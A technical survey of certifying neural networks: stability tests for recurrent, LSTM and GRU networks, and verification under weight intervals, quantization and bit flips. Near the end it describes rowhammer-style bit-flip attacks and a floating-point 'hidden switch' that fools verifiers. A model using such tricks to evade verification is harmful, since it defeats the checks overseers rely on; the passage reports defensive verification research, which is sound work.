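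The structured singular value, μ, is also hard to compute. In *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation*, Braatz, Young and colleagues proved in 1994 that computing μ is NP-hard when some or all of the uncertain parameters are real. They rewrote a known hard optimization problem as a μ problem of about the same size, with the constraints as uncertainty and the objective as a performance requirement. Toker and Özbay later proved that the purely complex case is hard as well. Even approximating μ is hard when the parameters are real, as Fu showed in *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable*. These results concern the worst case. Braatz and colleagues stress that practical algorithms remain possible, and the good performance of the μ bounds on typical engineering problems supports this.

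Recurrent networks are even harder to certify. Blondel and Tsitsiklis report that for x(t+1) = σ(Ax(t)), where σ cuts each number off at 0 and 1, no algorithm can decide in general whether all trajectories converge to zero, even when every weight is known exactly. The slope of σ lies between 0 and 1, like that of tanh, so the slope test applies to these networks. But since no algorithm can decide every case, the test must leave some stable networks uncertified.

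Young and colleagues connect the exact theorems with the rank of M. Polynomials with affine coefficients, including Kharitonov's, correspond to matrices M of rank one, whose columns are all multiples of one column. For these matrices, μ equals its convex upper bound whenever some choice of scaling attains that bound, and there is no need to check edges. For some matrices of rank two, the bound is not exact. Control theory's exact answers thus also depend on restricted structure. The weights of a multilayer network lack this structure because they multiply one another from layer to layer.

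## Testing a trained recurrent network with an inequality on its weights

No fast exact test exists for a general network, so the usual approach is to check an inequality on the weights that is sufficient for stability. This requires computing a few matrix norms but no simulation.

### The norm test and a change of scale

For a recurrent network $x(t+1) = \varphi(Wx(t) + u(t))$ whose activation slopes lie between 0 and 1, the simplest such inequality is the norm test already described, ‖W‖ < 1. Take

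$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1.2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its norm is about 1.38, so the test fails. A change of scale is enough to certify the network, as it was for the earlier matrix with 0.9 on its diagonal and 5 in the corner.

Let S be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 4, and measure the difference e between two trajectories by ‖Se‖, which counts the second coordinate four times as heavily. In these coordinates the weight matrix becomes

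$$SWS^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.3 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

with norm about 0.67. The diagonal inequality $W^\top DW - D \prec 0$ from absolute stability theory therefore holds with $D = S^2$, and the network is contracting. In ordinary distance the result is $\lVert e(t)\rVert \le 4\cdot 0.67^t\,\lVert e(0)\rVert$, where the factor 4 leaves room for some growth at the start. For a larger network, an LMI solver can search for the scale.

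The test suits echo state networks particularly well because their designers draw W at random, keep it fixed, and train only the output weights, which compute the output from the state. A single scaled-norm test before training therefore stays valid whatever values the output weights take.

### The slack is a range of weights

The scaled norm of 0.67 leaves a slack of about 0.33, which is room for the weights to change. If further training adds a matrix E to W, then

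$$\lVert S(W+E)S^{-1}\rVert \le 0.672 + \lVert SES^{-1}\rVert,$$

so the certificate survives every E with $\lVert SES^{-1}\rVert < 0.328$. The scaling divides the upper-right entry of E by 4 and multiplies the lower-left entry by 4. All four weights may therefore move at once within this box:

| Weight | Certified range |
|---|---|
| Upper left and lower right | 0.5 ± 0.16 |
| Upper right | 1.2 ± 0.64 |
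| Lower left | 0 ± 0.04 |

A single calculation guarantees stability for every weight matrix in the box. Because the same S works for all of them, the guarantee holds even if the weights change within the box during a run.

The lower-left weight has the smallest tolerance because it closes a feedback loop between the two units. A larger scale factor shrinks this tolerance further. With a factor of 100, the norm drops to 0.506 and the slack grows to 0.49, but the lower-left weight can move by only about 0.005. The slack also understates how far the weight can move. If the other three weights stay fixed, the network loses contraction only when the lower-left weight reaches about 0.208. Recomputing the norm with a scale factor of 2.4 certifies every value from 0 up to that point.

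### Input-to-state stability of an LSTM

An LSTM layer has two state vectors, a cell state c that serves as its memory and a hidden state h that it passes on. With ∘ for entry-by-entry multiplication, they follow

$$c^+ = f\circ c + i\circ g, \qquad h^+ = o\circ\tanh(c^+).$$

The forget gate f, input gate i and output gate o are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1. Each has the form $\sigma(U_ju + R_jh + b_j)$, where σ is the logistic function, $U_j$ holds the input weights, $R_j$ the recurrent weights and $b_j$ the biases. The candidate g has the same form with tanh in place of σ.

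A forget gate below 1 makes the cell lose part of its content at every step. A proof needs a bound strictly below 1, and this is where the limits on the input come in. If no input exceeds 1 in size, the forget gate never exceeds

$$\bar\sigma_f = \sigma\big(\lVert[\,U_f\;\;R_f\;\;b_f\,]\rVert_\infty\big),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute values along a row. A row sum of 2 gives a bound of 0.88. A row sum of 5 gives 0.993, and a cell that keeps 99.3 per cent of its content at each step takes over a hundred steps to lose half of it. Unlimited inputs could push the gate as close to 1 as one likes.

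With the corresponding bounds for the other gates, the sizes of c and h after one step are at most M times their sizes before it, plus terms that depend on the inputs and biases, where

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} \bar\sigma_f & \bar\sigma_i\lVert R_g\rVert \\ \bar\sigma_o\bar\sigma_f & \bar\sigma_o\bar\sigma_i\lVert R_g\rVert \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the powers of the 2-by-2 matrix M shrink to zero, the layer is input-to-state stable. The published conditions differ mainly in how they measure M.

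Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, use the sum of the absolute values of all states as a Lyapunov function and arrive at

$$(1+\bar\sigma_o)\,\bar\sigma_f < 1, \qquad (1+\bar\sigma_o)\,\bar\sigma_i\lVert R_g\rVert_1 < 1.$$

These are the column sums of M. De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-Norm-Based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, use the larger row sum instead, which is always the upper one:

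$$\bar\sigma_f + \bar\sigma_i\lVert R_g\rVert_\infty < 1.$$

They compare it with a condition that Terzi and colleagues published in 2021, $\bar\sigma_f + \bar\sigma_o\bar\sigma_i\lVert R_g\rVert_2 < 1$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the operator norm. The left side is the spectral radius of M, which never exceeds the largest row sum or the largest column sum. In a layer with a single cell, the three norms of $R_g$ are equal, so any such layer that satisfies either of the other conditions also satisfies the 2021 condition. Two single-cell examples show that neither of those other conditions implies the other. Both cells have $\bar\sigma_i = \bar\sigma_o = 0.6$, and a cell passes if its value is below 1.

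| Condition | $\bar\sigma_f = 0.8$, $R_g = 0.3$ | $\bar\sigma_f = 0.6$, $R_g = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, larger column sum | 1.28 | 0.96 |
| 2025, larger row sum | 0.98 | 1.20 |
| 2021, spectral radius | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The 2019 condition limits how long a cell can retain information. A gate bound computed this way is never below 0.5, so $1+\bar\sigma_o$ is at least 1.5 and $\bar\sigma_f$ must stay below two thirds. A cell that receives nothing new then loses more than half its content in two steps. The 2025 condition lets $\bar\sigma_f$ approach 1 as long as $R_g$ is small enough. De Carli and colleagues stress that their condition involves fewer weights, since the output gate drops out, and argue that this steadies training. Having fewer weights is convenient but does not make the condition easier to satisfy.

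The 2019 and 2025 conditions also certify a box of weights without further work. Reducing the absolute value of any weight never increases their left sides, so if a network passes, every network whose weights are no larger in absolute value passes too.

### Two trajectories with different gates

ISS keeps one trajectory bounded. Incremental ISS compares two trajectories, $s^a$ and $s^b$, that may have different inputs as well as different starting states:

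$$\lVert s^a(t)-s^b(t)\rVert \le \beta(\lVert s^a(0)-s^b(0)\rVert, t) + \gamma(\max\lVert u^a-u^b\rVert).$$

The functions β and γ are of the same kind as in ISS. Under identical inputs, the two trajectories converge regardless of their starting states, as with contraction. This is harder to prove for an LSTM because the gates take different values along the two trajectories, and a difference in the forget gate multiplies the cell state.

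Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, require the spectral radius of the following matrix to be below 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \bar\sigma_f & \alpha \\ \bar\sigma_o\bar\sigma_f & \bar\sigma_o\alpha + \tfrac14\tanh(\bar c)\lVert R_o\rVert \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \alpha = \tfrac14\bar c\,\lVert R_f\rVert + \bar\sigma_i\lVert R_g\rVert + \tfrac14\bar g\,\lVert R_i\rVert.$$

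The factors of $1/4$ are the maximum slope of the logistic function. The number $\bar g$ bounds the candidate, and $\bar c = \bar\sigma_i\bar g/(1-\bar\sigma_f)$ bounds the cell state. Raising $\bar\sigma_f$ from 0.8 to 0.95 makes $\bar c$ four times as large, so a network with a long memory can pass the test only if the feedback into its forget gate is weak.

They improve on earlier work by tightening the bounds. The older calculation, which Terzi and colleagues used, assumes that the hidden state can be as large as 1. But the resulting gate bounds imply a smaller limit on the hidden state, which gives smaller gate bounds, and so on. For example, take a single cell in which every gate and the candidate have input weight 0.1, recurrent weight 0.6 and no bias. The first calculation gives a spectral radius of 1.17, so the cell fails the test, but it also shows that the hidden state never exceeds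 0.56. Repeating the calculation with that limit gives a spectral radius of 0.95, and the cell passes. Further rounds reduce the limit to about 0.10 and the spectral radius to 0.75.

The starting state must lie within the smaller limits, but users normally start an LSTM at zero, which meets this condition. On 20 single-cell networks with random weights, 20 rounds lowered the spectral radius by 32 per cent on average, and all the networks then passed.

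Miller and Hardt have an LSTM condition too, and it is much stricter. If $\bar f$ is the largest value the forget gate can take, they require

$$\lVert R_i\rVert_\infty, \lVert R_o\rVert_\infty < 1-\bar f, \qquad \lVert R_g\rVert_\infty \le \tfrac14(1-\bar f), \qquad \lVert R_f\rVert_\infty < (1-\bar f)^2.$$

At $\bar f = 0.8$, the row sums of the four matrices can be at most 0.2, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.04, respectively. Even then, the ordinary distance between two trajectories need not shrink at every step. The proof shows that it shrinks over blocks of several steps, whose length grows with the logarithm of the number of cells.

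### Gated recurrent units

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler design with a single state vector:

$$x^+ = z\circ x + (1-z)\circ\tanh(U_ru + R_r(f\circ x) + b_r).$$

The new state is an average of the old state and a candidate, weighted by the update gate z. The forget gate f scales the old state used to compute the candidate. Both gates are logistic functions of the input and the state. The candidate lies between −1 and 1, so a state that starts in that range stays there.

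Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, prove ISS under the condition

$$\lVert R_r\rVert_\infty\,\bar\sigma_f < 1.$$

The update gate does not appear. It affects how fast the state moves towards the candidate, and limited inputs keep it below 1. Incremental ISS does depend on it, because the update gate can differ between the two trajectories. For states that start between −1 and 1, the condition is

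$$\lVert R_r\rVert_\infty\left(\tfrac14\lVert R_f\rVert_\infty + \bar\sigma_f\right) < 1 - \frac14\,\frac{1+\bar\varphi_r}{1-\bar\sigma_z}\,\lVert R_z\rVert_\infty,$$

where $\bar\varphi_r$ bounds the candidate. The last term grows quickly as the update gate approaches 1, where the unit holds its state almost unchanged. At $\bar\sigma_z = 0.95$, the row sums of $R_z$ must stay below 0.2 whatever the other weights are. For starting states outside the range, Bonassi and colleagues give a stricter version. They also show that such a state enters the range after finitely many steps, and the condition above applies from then on.

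### Several layers

In a stacked network, each layer's state is the next layer's input. A stacked LSTM or GRU network is stable if every layer passes its own test. The hidden state of an LSTM layer always lies between −1 and 1, and so does a GRU state that starts there, so each layer's output stays within the input limits that the next layer's test assumes. Once differences in the first layer's state have died out, the second layer receives nearly identical inputs and its own differences die out, and so on up the stack.

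This argument is standard for ISS. For incremental ISS, Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini knew of a general theorem only in continuous time, so they proved the discrete-time result for GRUs directly. Yoshihara and colleagues did the same for LSTMs, with a bound that takes longer to decay in deeper networks. For a disturbance that starts in the first of three layers, the bound contains the factor (t+2)(t+1)/2. With a rate of 0.9 in every layer, the bound falls below one per cent at step 130, compared with step 44 without this factor.

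### Checking after training or training to pass

An engineer can check the inequality once, after training, or enforce it during training. Networks rarely satisfy it unless training enforces it. In every comparison below, the networks trained without the constraint failed their condition, often by a huge margin.

Miller and Hardt bring the norm of W back below 1 by projection. They compute the singular values of W, the factors by which W stretches certain perpendicular directions, and reduce any that are 1 or more to just below 1. For an LSTM they rescale the rows of the weight matrices. The network then satisfies the condition at every stage of training, but projection in the ordinary norm can damage a network that was already contracting. In the 2-by-2 example, it would reduce the upper-right weight from 1.2 to about 0.86 and the two diagonal weights from 0.5 to about 0.38 without making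 the network more stable.

A penalty is easier to add to standard training software. The training program adds to the error a term that is positive when the inequality fails or comes within a chosen margin of failing. This encourages stability but doesn't guarantee it, so someone still has to check the final weights. De Carli and colleagues check every 25 iterations and save a set of weights only if it passes and also improves the error on held-out data. The 2019 LSTM study used a solver that handles constraints directly, which is practical for a network of five cells. Recurrent equilibrium networks need neither projection nor a penalty, because they compute their weights in a way that always satisfies the inequality.

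### What the constraint costs in accuracy

Most of the evidence comes from small models of physical plants. In 2019 Bonassi and colleagues trained their five-cell LSTM on 4,400 samples from a simulated process that neutralizes acid. The network reached a fit of 98 per cent on validation data, but they report no results from an unconstrained network for comparison. The ISS bound on the output was possibly too loose to be useful, so they also simulated 2,964 random combinations of input and starting state. With that many simulations, it is nearly certain that the output exceeds the largest value seen in at most one per cent of cases drawn in the same way.

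The studies that trained both versions of a network give a better idea of the cost.

| Study and task | Network | With constraint | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonassi and colleagues, four simulated water tanks | GRU, 3 layers of 7 units | fit 97.05% | fit 97.21% |
| Yoshihara and colleagues, two simulated water tanks | LSTM, 22 cells | mean error 0.010 | mean error 0.007 |
| Miller and Hardt, labelling words in flight queries | LSTM | F1 score 94.6 | F1 score 95.1 |
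| Miller and Hardt, predicting the next character | plain recurrent network | 1.9 bits | 1.8 bits |
| Miller and Hardt, predicting the next character | LSTM | 1.9 bits | 1.4 bits |

(A higher fit or F1 score is better, and a lower error or number of bits is better.)

On the four tanks, the constraint barely reduced accuracy but lengthened training from 383 passes through the data to 640. The constrained GRU met the condition with a margin of 0.05, while the unconstrained one missed it by more than 3,000. According to Bonassi and colleagues, accuracy fell so little because the plant itself seems to have the same stability property as the network, judging from 2,000 random simulations.

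De Carli and colleagues used measurements from twelve experiments on a real industrial oven that shrinks plastic film around packs of bottles. Each experiment lasted between 2 and 7.5 hours, with seven inputs and twelve measured temperatures. Their LSTM had about 78,000 parameters and their GRU about 891,000. Both had a better median fit when trained for ISS, which De Carli and colleagues take as a sign that the constraint helps generalization. The evidence is weak because they tested on a single experiment, and because they tuned the layer sizes and learning rates for the constrained networks and reused them for the unconstrained ones. Miller and Hardt instead tuned their settings for the unconstrained networks and reused them for the constrained ones.

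For the two tanks, Yoshihara and colleagues also measured recovery time, the time the output takes to return to normal after a burst of false sensor readings. The unconstrained LSTM took 21 to 24 time units to recover, and the constrained one took about 1. The bound calculated from the constrained network's weights alone was 19.3 time units, which is correct but about twenty times the measured time. The constrained network had the larger error, however, with a maximum of 0.21 for the mildest burst, compared with 0.03 for the unconstrained network. Training without the constraint but with random bursts added to the data shortened recovery to under 5 time units at best, but none of those networks passed the test.

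The unconstrained LSTM's test matrix had a spectral radius of about $1.5\times10^{11}$, yet the network recovered from every burst in the experiment. It may be stable for all inputs or fail on some that nobody tried.

### The objection about memory

The main objection to all these tests is that they exclude networks with long memory. A feedforward network given only a long enough window of recent inputs can reproduce a contracting network's outputs to any chosen accuracy. Miller and Hardt prove that the equivalence extends to training. If a contracting network and its windowed version start from the same weights and are trained by gradient descent, which reduces the error in small steps, they end with nearly the same weights and predictions, provided the window is long enough. This raises the question of why one would use a recurrent network for any task that a stable one can do well enough.

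The theorem about training has limited practical use. It assumes that the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and Miller and Hardt give examples with slower-shrinking steps that violate the bound. The required window grows only with the logarithm of the number of training steps, but the multiplier is so large that ten thousand steps require a window of tens of thousands of inputs, at a contraction rate of 0.9 and with the theorem's unspecified constants set to 1. The result for a network that has finished training is far more useful, because it required a window of only 66 inputs for the single neuron.

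A finite memory can also be long. At a rate of 0.99, the same formula gives a window of 917 inputs. The recurrent form is useful even when it adds no memory in principle, because a recurrent network summarizes that window in its state and does one update per step, while the windowed model that Miller and Hardt construct must process all 917 inputs for every output.

Miller and Hardt doubt that unconstrained networks use much long-term memory. They found that models which fail the stability condition often behave stably on the data they receive. They argue that when a stable and an unstable model perform equally well, either the task does not need long-term memory or the unstable model does not have it. This explanation fits the plain networks in their experiments, which performed as well or nearly as well under the constraint. It fits the LSTMs less well, because the constraint made them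 clearly worse at predicting text. However, the LSTM condition is so strict that its strictness, rather than stability itself, may have caused the loss.

The objection matters little for a model of a water tank or an oven, because the effects of such a system's past fade over time. It matters more for tasks in which an early input must affect a much later output. Yoshihara and colleagues expect the loss of accuracy to grow and their recovery bound to become looser as tasks depend more on long-term memory, and they suggest looking for less restrictive conditions.

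## Certifying every network in a box of weights

A recurrent network that passes a norm test by a margin stays stable throughout a box of weights. A feedforward network has no state that could converge, so certifying it means showing that its output is acceptable for every weight setting in the box and every admissible input. For a classifier, this usually means that the correct label gets the highest score.

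### Where the intervals come from

Quantization saves memory by storing each weight with only a few bits. An 8-bit format has 256 levels, so rounding to the nearest level moves a weight by at most half a step, or about 0.2 per cent of the range of the layer's weights. Once the weights are rounded, an engineer could verify that single network directly. A certificate for the whole box is more useful before the engineer has chosen a rounding rule, because it covers every rule that keeps the weights inside their intervals.

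Components in analog chips vary slightly from one device to the next, so every weight is slightly off by an unknown amount. *ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites these imperfections and bit errors in digital hardware as reasons for certifying intervals of weights.

A bit error can be far larger than a rounding error. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one flipped bit changes an 8-bit weight from 85 to −43. The change is 128 steps, or 256 times the largest rounding error. An attacker can cause such flips without direct access to the network's memory, by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows of the memory chip until charge leaks across. The usual attack tools can flip only one bit. Certifying a network against this fault therefore requires a box that is wide in one weight and has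 no width in the others, whereas rounding and analog variation require a box with a small width in every weight.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper bound through the network layer by layer. People mostly use it with intervals for the inputs, but it works for weights too. For each neuron:

1. Multiply each input interval by its weight interval. The product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of end points.
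2. Add up the lower ends, add up the upper ends, and include the interval for the bias.
3. Apply the activation function to both ends. This is valid for any function that never decreases, such as tanh or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero.
4. Use the result as an input interval for the next layer.

Suppose a ReLU neuron has one input equal to 1 and another in [0, 1], with weights in [0.9, 1.1] and [−0.6, −0.4] respectively. The products lie in [0.9, 1.1] and [−0.6, 0], so their sum lies in [0.3, 1.1], which ReLU leaves unchanged. If the next weight is in [−0.1, 0.1], the four products of the endpoints are ±0.03 and ±0.11, so the output lies in [−0.11, 0.11].

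Each step encloses every value that can occur, so the final interval does too. This takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once, and it covers infinitely many networks.

### What grows with depth

Take a chain of layers with one neuron each, where every weight is 1 ± 0.1 and the input is 1.

| Layers | Enclosure of the output |
|---|---|
| 1 | [0.90, 1.10] |
| 5 | [0.59, 1.61] |
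| 10 | [0.35, 2.59] |
| 20 | [0.12, 6.73] |

The IBP bounds are exact here, so the wide range reflects real differences between the networks' outputs. The output is the product of the weights, which reaches the lower bound when every weight is 0.9 and the upper bound when every weight is 1.1. Keeping the output of ten layers within 10 per cent of its nominal value would require a tolerance of about 0.96 per cent on each weight.

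The growth has a simple form. If a weight is w ± ρ and its input is x ± r, the product deviates from wx by at most

$$|w|\,r + \rho\,|x| + \rho\,r.$$

The first term is the old uncertainty multiplied by the weight, the second is the uncertainty that this layer adds, and the third is their interaction. When a neuron has many inputs, the terms add up over all its connections, so the old uncertainty grows whenever the absolute values of the incoming weights sum to more than 1, as they usually do in a wide network.

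IBP can also widen the bounds when the true range does not grow. Suppose a layer of two linear neurons rotates its input by 45 degrees. Each output is a sum or difference of the two inputs divided by √2, so input intervals of half-width r become output intervals of half-width √2·r. Eight such layers return every point to where it started, but the final enclosure is 16 times as wide as the original box, even with exact weights. This happens because IBP stores only one interval per neuron and ignores that both neurons depend on the same inputs.

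### What sharing loses

The same thing happens when several connections use the same weight. Consider

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(wx) - \mathrm{ReLU}(wx), \qquad w \in [0.9, 1.1],\quad x = 1.$$

The result is always 0, but IBP encloses each term in [0.9, 1.1] and their difference in [−0.2, 0.2]. This interval would be exact if the terms used two separate weights, since one could be 0.9 while the other is 1.1. In effect, IBP certifies a larger family of networks in which each use of a weight can vary independently.

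Many networks share weights. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position of an image, and a recurrent network applies the same matrix at every time step. How much IBP loses by treating the copies as independent depends on whether their effects on the output reinforce or cancel each other. If the ten-layer chain used a single shared weight, its output would be $w^{10}$ and its range would still be [0.35, 2.59], so IBP would lose nothing. For a recurrent network, the larger family that IBP covers is also useful because it includes networks whose weights change from step to step.

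One remedy is to cut the interval for w into pieces. With 20 pieces, the bound on the difference shrinks to ±0.01. But cutting each of m weights into 20 pieces makes $20^m$ boxes, too many to check when there are more than a few weights.

### Bounds on the margin

Some methods skip the individual neurons and bound only the difference between two scores. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, published an early bound of this type. They let every weight in layer N of an L-layer network change by up to ε and show that the margin between labels i and j changes by at most

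$$\varepsilon\;\lVert z^{N-1}\rVert_1\;\Big(\prod_{k=N+1}^{L-1}\lVert W^k\rVert_\infty\Big)\;\lVert w_i - w_j\rVert_1.$$

Here $z^{N-1}$ is the input to layer N, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values, $\lVert W^k\rVert_\infty$ is the largest row sum of absolute weights in layer k, and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the rows of the last matrix that compute the two scores. Varying the weights in layer N changes each sum there by at most $\varepsilon\lVert z^{N-1}\rVert_1$. Each later layer multiplies this error by at most its largest row sum, and the last factor converts it into a change in the margin. If the last layer itself varies, the bound is $2\varepsilon\lVert z^{L-1}\rVert_1$.

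For example, a 28-by-28 image with a tenth of its pixels fully bright has $\lVert x\rVert_1 \approx 78$. Suppose the first of three layers varies, the second has a largest row sum of 3, and the last factor is 2. The margin then changes by at most about 470ε, so a margin of 5 stays positive when each first-layer weight changes by up to about 0.01.

The bound takes the worst row in every layer and ignores neurons that ReLU has switched off, so it loosens quickly as layers are added. Its advantage is that it is an explicit formula. Tsai and colleagues put it into the training loss to obtain networks that tolerate larger changes, and extend the analysis to several layers at once.

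In 2020, Weng and colleagues published a method that bounds the network more closely, using linear functions above and below it. According to Zubair and colleagues, the method gives each row of a weight matrix its own tolerance, and quantization that took the certified tolerances into account gave better accuracy.

### Keeping the weights as symbols

Keeping the weight symbolic solves the shared-weight example more cleanly than splitting intervals. We write w = 1 + 0.1α, where α is between −1 and 1. Both terms are then 1 + 0.1α, so their difference is exactly 0.

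Star sets do this for whole layers. A star set consists of all points

$$c + \alpha_1v_1 + \cdots + \alpha_mv_m, \qquad P\alpha \le q,$$

where c is a centre, the v's are directions, and the linear inequalities limit the α's. In ModelStar, the uncertain weights supply the directions. If the input is fixed and only one layer varies, that layer's output is linear in its weights, so the star set describes it exactly. According to VeriVITAL's *Weight Perturbation Verification (ModelStar)*, the documentation of the software, one α may act on several weights, such as all the weights in a row.

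The later layers introduce approximation. When a neuron's sum z can range from l < 0 to u > 0, no linear expression equals ReLU over the whole range, because ReLU bends at zero. Verifiers instead bound it above by the line u(z − l)/(u − l) and below by either 0 or z. This linear relaxation is tightest when few sums can change sign.

A second varying layer is a different difficulty. Two weights in sequence multiply to

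$$(1+0.1\alpha_1)(1+0.1\alpha_2) = 1 + 0.1\alpha_1 + 0.1\alpha_2 + 0.01\,\alpha_1\alpha_2.$$

The last term is not linear. Replacing it with an independent error of ±0.01 gives [0.79, 1.21], while the true range is [0.81, 1.21]. The interval is only slightly too wide here, but deeper networks have more products of this kind. Bondalakunta and Prabhakar's *Star based Reachability Analysis of Interval Neural Networks* also encloses the outputs of ReLU networks whose weights and biases are all intervals, using a generalized star set.

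In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested ModelStar on a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has five hidden layers of 1,024, 512, 256, 256 and 256 neurons, and about 1.6 million weights. They let all the weights in one layer at a time vary by up to a set fraction of that layer's weight range, from 0.05 per cent (equivalent to rounding to 10 bits) to 0.4 per cent (7 bits). With 0.2 per cent in the fourth layer, ModelStar certified 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for the 2020 method. The answer for the uncertified images is unknown.

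Each of those 69 results certifies a whole box of weights for only one image. The results also do not cover ordinary 8-bit quantization, which rounds all the layers at once. ModelStar can handle several layers in principle, but Tumlin and colleagues report that varying wide layers or several layers makes the star sets much larger and the computation much slower.

### Flipped bits

A memory fault can produce only finitely many damaged networks, so one could verify each separately. For a network with a million 8-bit weights, there are 8 million ways to flip one bit and 162 million ways to flip up to four bits in the same weight.

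Zhang and colleagues reduce the work by analyzing all the flips in one weight together. In one of their examples, a single flip can change a 4-bit weight from −1 to 7, −5, −3 or −2, so they replace the weight with the interval [−5, 7] and run one analysis with linear relaxations. This interval includes values that no flip produces, such as those from 0 to 6. If the proof fails, they can divide the interval into smaller ones. If it still fails for some weights, they use a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The solver can give an exact answer but often takes much longer.

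Their networks had between 30 and 5,120 hidden neurons and weights of 4 to 8 bits, and the attacker could flip one to four bits, by default in a single parameter. The interval analysis proved a similar number of cases to checking each damaged network, and was up to 30 times faster. They certified most of the undamaged networks in their benchmark against such attacks. But they quantize only the stored parameters, and the certificate doesn't cover bit flips in activations during a run.

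### Why exact certification changes character

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that products of unknown weights and unknown activations make exact certification a harder kind of problem. His definitions separate the parameters in memory from the connections that use them. An architecture has P stored parameters and a table that assigns one of them to each connection, so several connections can share a parameter. A box parameter specification gives each parameter a nominal value $\theta_p^0$ and a tolerance $\delta_p$, and it stands for the set

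$$W = \prod_{p=1}^{P}\,[\theta_p^0 - \delta_p,\; \theta_p^0 + \delta_p].$$

A parameter with tolerance 0 is exact. Linear inequalities describe a set A of inputs and a set B of outputs. There are two questions about the network $N_\theta$:

- The fault question asks whether some θ in W and some x in A give an output in B, where B is the unsafe region.
- The safety question asks whether every θ in W and every x in A give an output in B, where B is now the safe region.

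The value of each neuron before its activation function is

$$\sum_u \theta_{uv}\,y_u + b_v,$$

where $y_u$ is the value of an earlier neuron u, $\theta_{uv}$ is the parameter on the connection from u to v, and $b_v$ is the bias. With known weights, this is linear in the unknown activations. If the neurons are also linear, the whole problem is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. With ReLU, the problem is as hard as NP-complete ones, but it stays linear once someone has guessed which neurons are switched on. When the weights are unknown too, every term is a product of two unknowns. Such a constraint is bilinear, and a chain of d layers produces products of d weights.

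The natural class for such problems is ∃ℝ, which contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Its counterpart ∀ℝ covers the problems of deciding whether a statement holds for all real numbers. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class. ∃ℝ includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

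Wurm proves that the fault question is ∃ℝ-complete even when every neuron just outputs its weighted sum. It remains ∃ℝ-complete when no more than two connections share a parameter, and it is equally hard with ReLU. The safety question is ∀ℝ-complete for ReLU networks, even when the only requirement is that one output be positive.

The proof starts from a problem already known to be ∃ℝ-complete, which is to decide whether a system of equations of the forms a + b = c and ab = 1 has a solution with each unknown in a given interval between ½ and 2. It encodes these equations in a network whose only input is fixed at 1, so a neuron with a single weight a has the value a. To impose ab = 1, Wurm adds a parameter q shared by two connections. One multiplies a by q, and the other gives a neuron the value q. The region B then requires q = b and qa = 1. Sums need only a linear equation between neurons.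 A fault exists exactly when the equations have a solution.

Such equations can have solutions that no computer stores exactly. For example, a + a = b and ab = 1 together give 2a² = 1, so the only fault between ½ and 2 is at a = 1/√2 and b = √2. But if memory can hold only finitely many values per weight, one can write down a faulty setting and check it. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues, who classify their bit-flip problem as NP-complete.

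For the safety question, Wurm adds an output h, the sum of the absolute errors in all the equations, using two ReLU neurons to compute each absolute value. The network is safe if h > 0 throughout the box. Since h is zero if and only if every equation holds, the network is safe exactly when the equations have no solution.

Tighter tolerances do not make certification easier. Both results hold even if every tolerance is at most $P^{-c}$, for any fixed exponent c. With c = 2, each tolerance in a network of a thousand parameters is at most one millionth. The network's tolerances come from the intervals for the unknowns in the original equation problem. That problem still involves products of unknowns when the intervals are this short, and it stays just as hard.

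Existing exact verifiers therefore cannot handle a range of weights simply by adding the weights as variables to their mixed-integer linear programs. According to Wurm, no reformulation as a mixed-integer linear program of reasonable size can work in general unless ∃ℝ equals NP.

Like the hardness results for interval matrices, these theorems concern the worst case and do not rule out conservative certificates. For the ten-layer chain, IBP finds the exact range with ten interval multiplications, even though the output is a polynomial of degree ten in the weights. Wurm's networks are also unusual because their safety depends on whether h can reach exactly zero. If a trained network's correct score leads by a wide margin, its safety does not depend on such an exact condition, and a crude bound may be enough to certify it.

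The result also does not cover ordinary fully connected networks, in which each weight has its own independent interval, because it needs one parameter shared by two connections. Nobody knows whether that case is ∃ℝ-hard, though with ReLU it is at least as hard as verification with known weights. The complexity is also unknown for a single faulty parameter that can take any value in an interval, and for the safety question in networks without an activation function. The theorem matches analog hardware, where all weights are slightly off at once, less closely than Wurm says, because his construction keeps many connections exact.

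### When the computer rounds

All these certificates treat weights and activations as real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of almost every operation, so a certificate that is correct for real numbers can be false for the network as it runs. For example, a neuron with three inputs equal to 1 and the weights $2^{24}$, 1 and $-2^{24}$ has an exact sum of 1. The common 32-bit floating-point format holds 24 significant binary digits, so it cannot represent $2^{24}+1$ and rounds it to $2^{24}$. Adding from left to right therefore gives 0, while adding the two large numbers first gives 1.

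Someone could use such a neuron as a hidden switch that behaves one way in the verifier and another way in the deployed network. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) cites Jia and Rinard, and separately Zombori and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that verifiers that ignore floating-point error can be fooled. In 2025, Szász and colleagues showed that the order of operations in deployment can also be used to fool verifiers.

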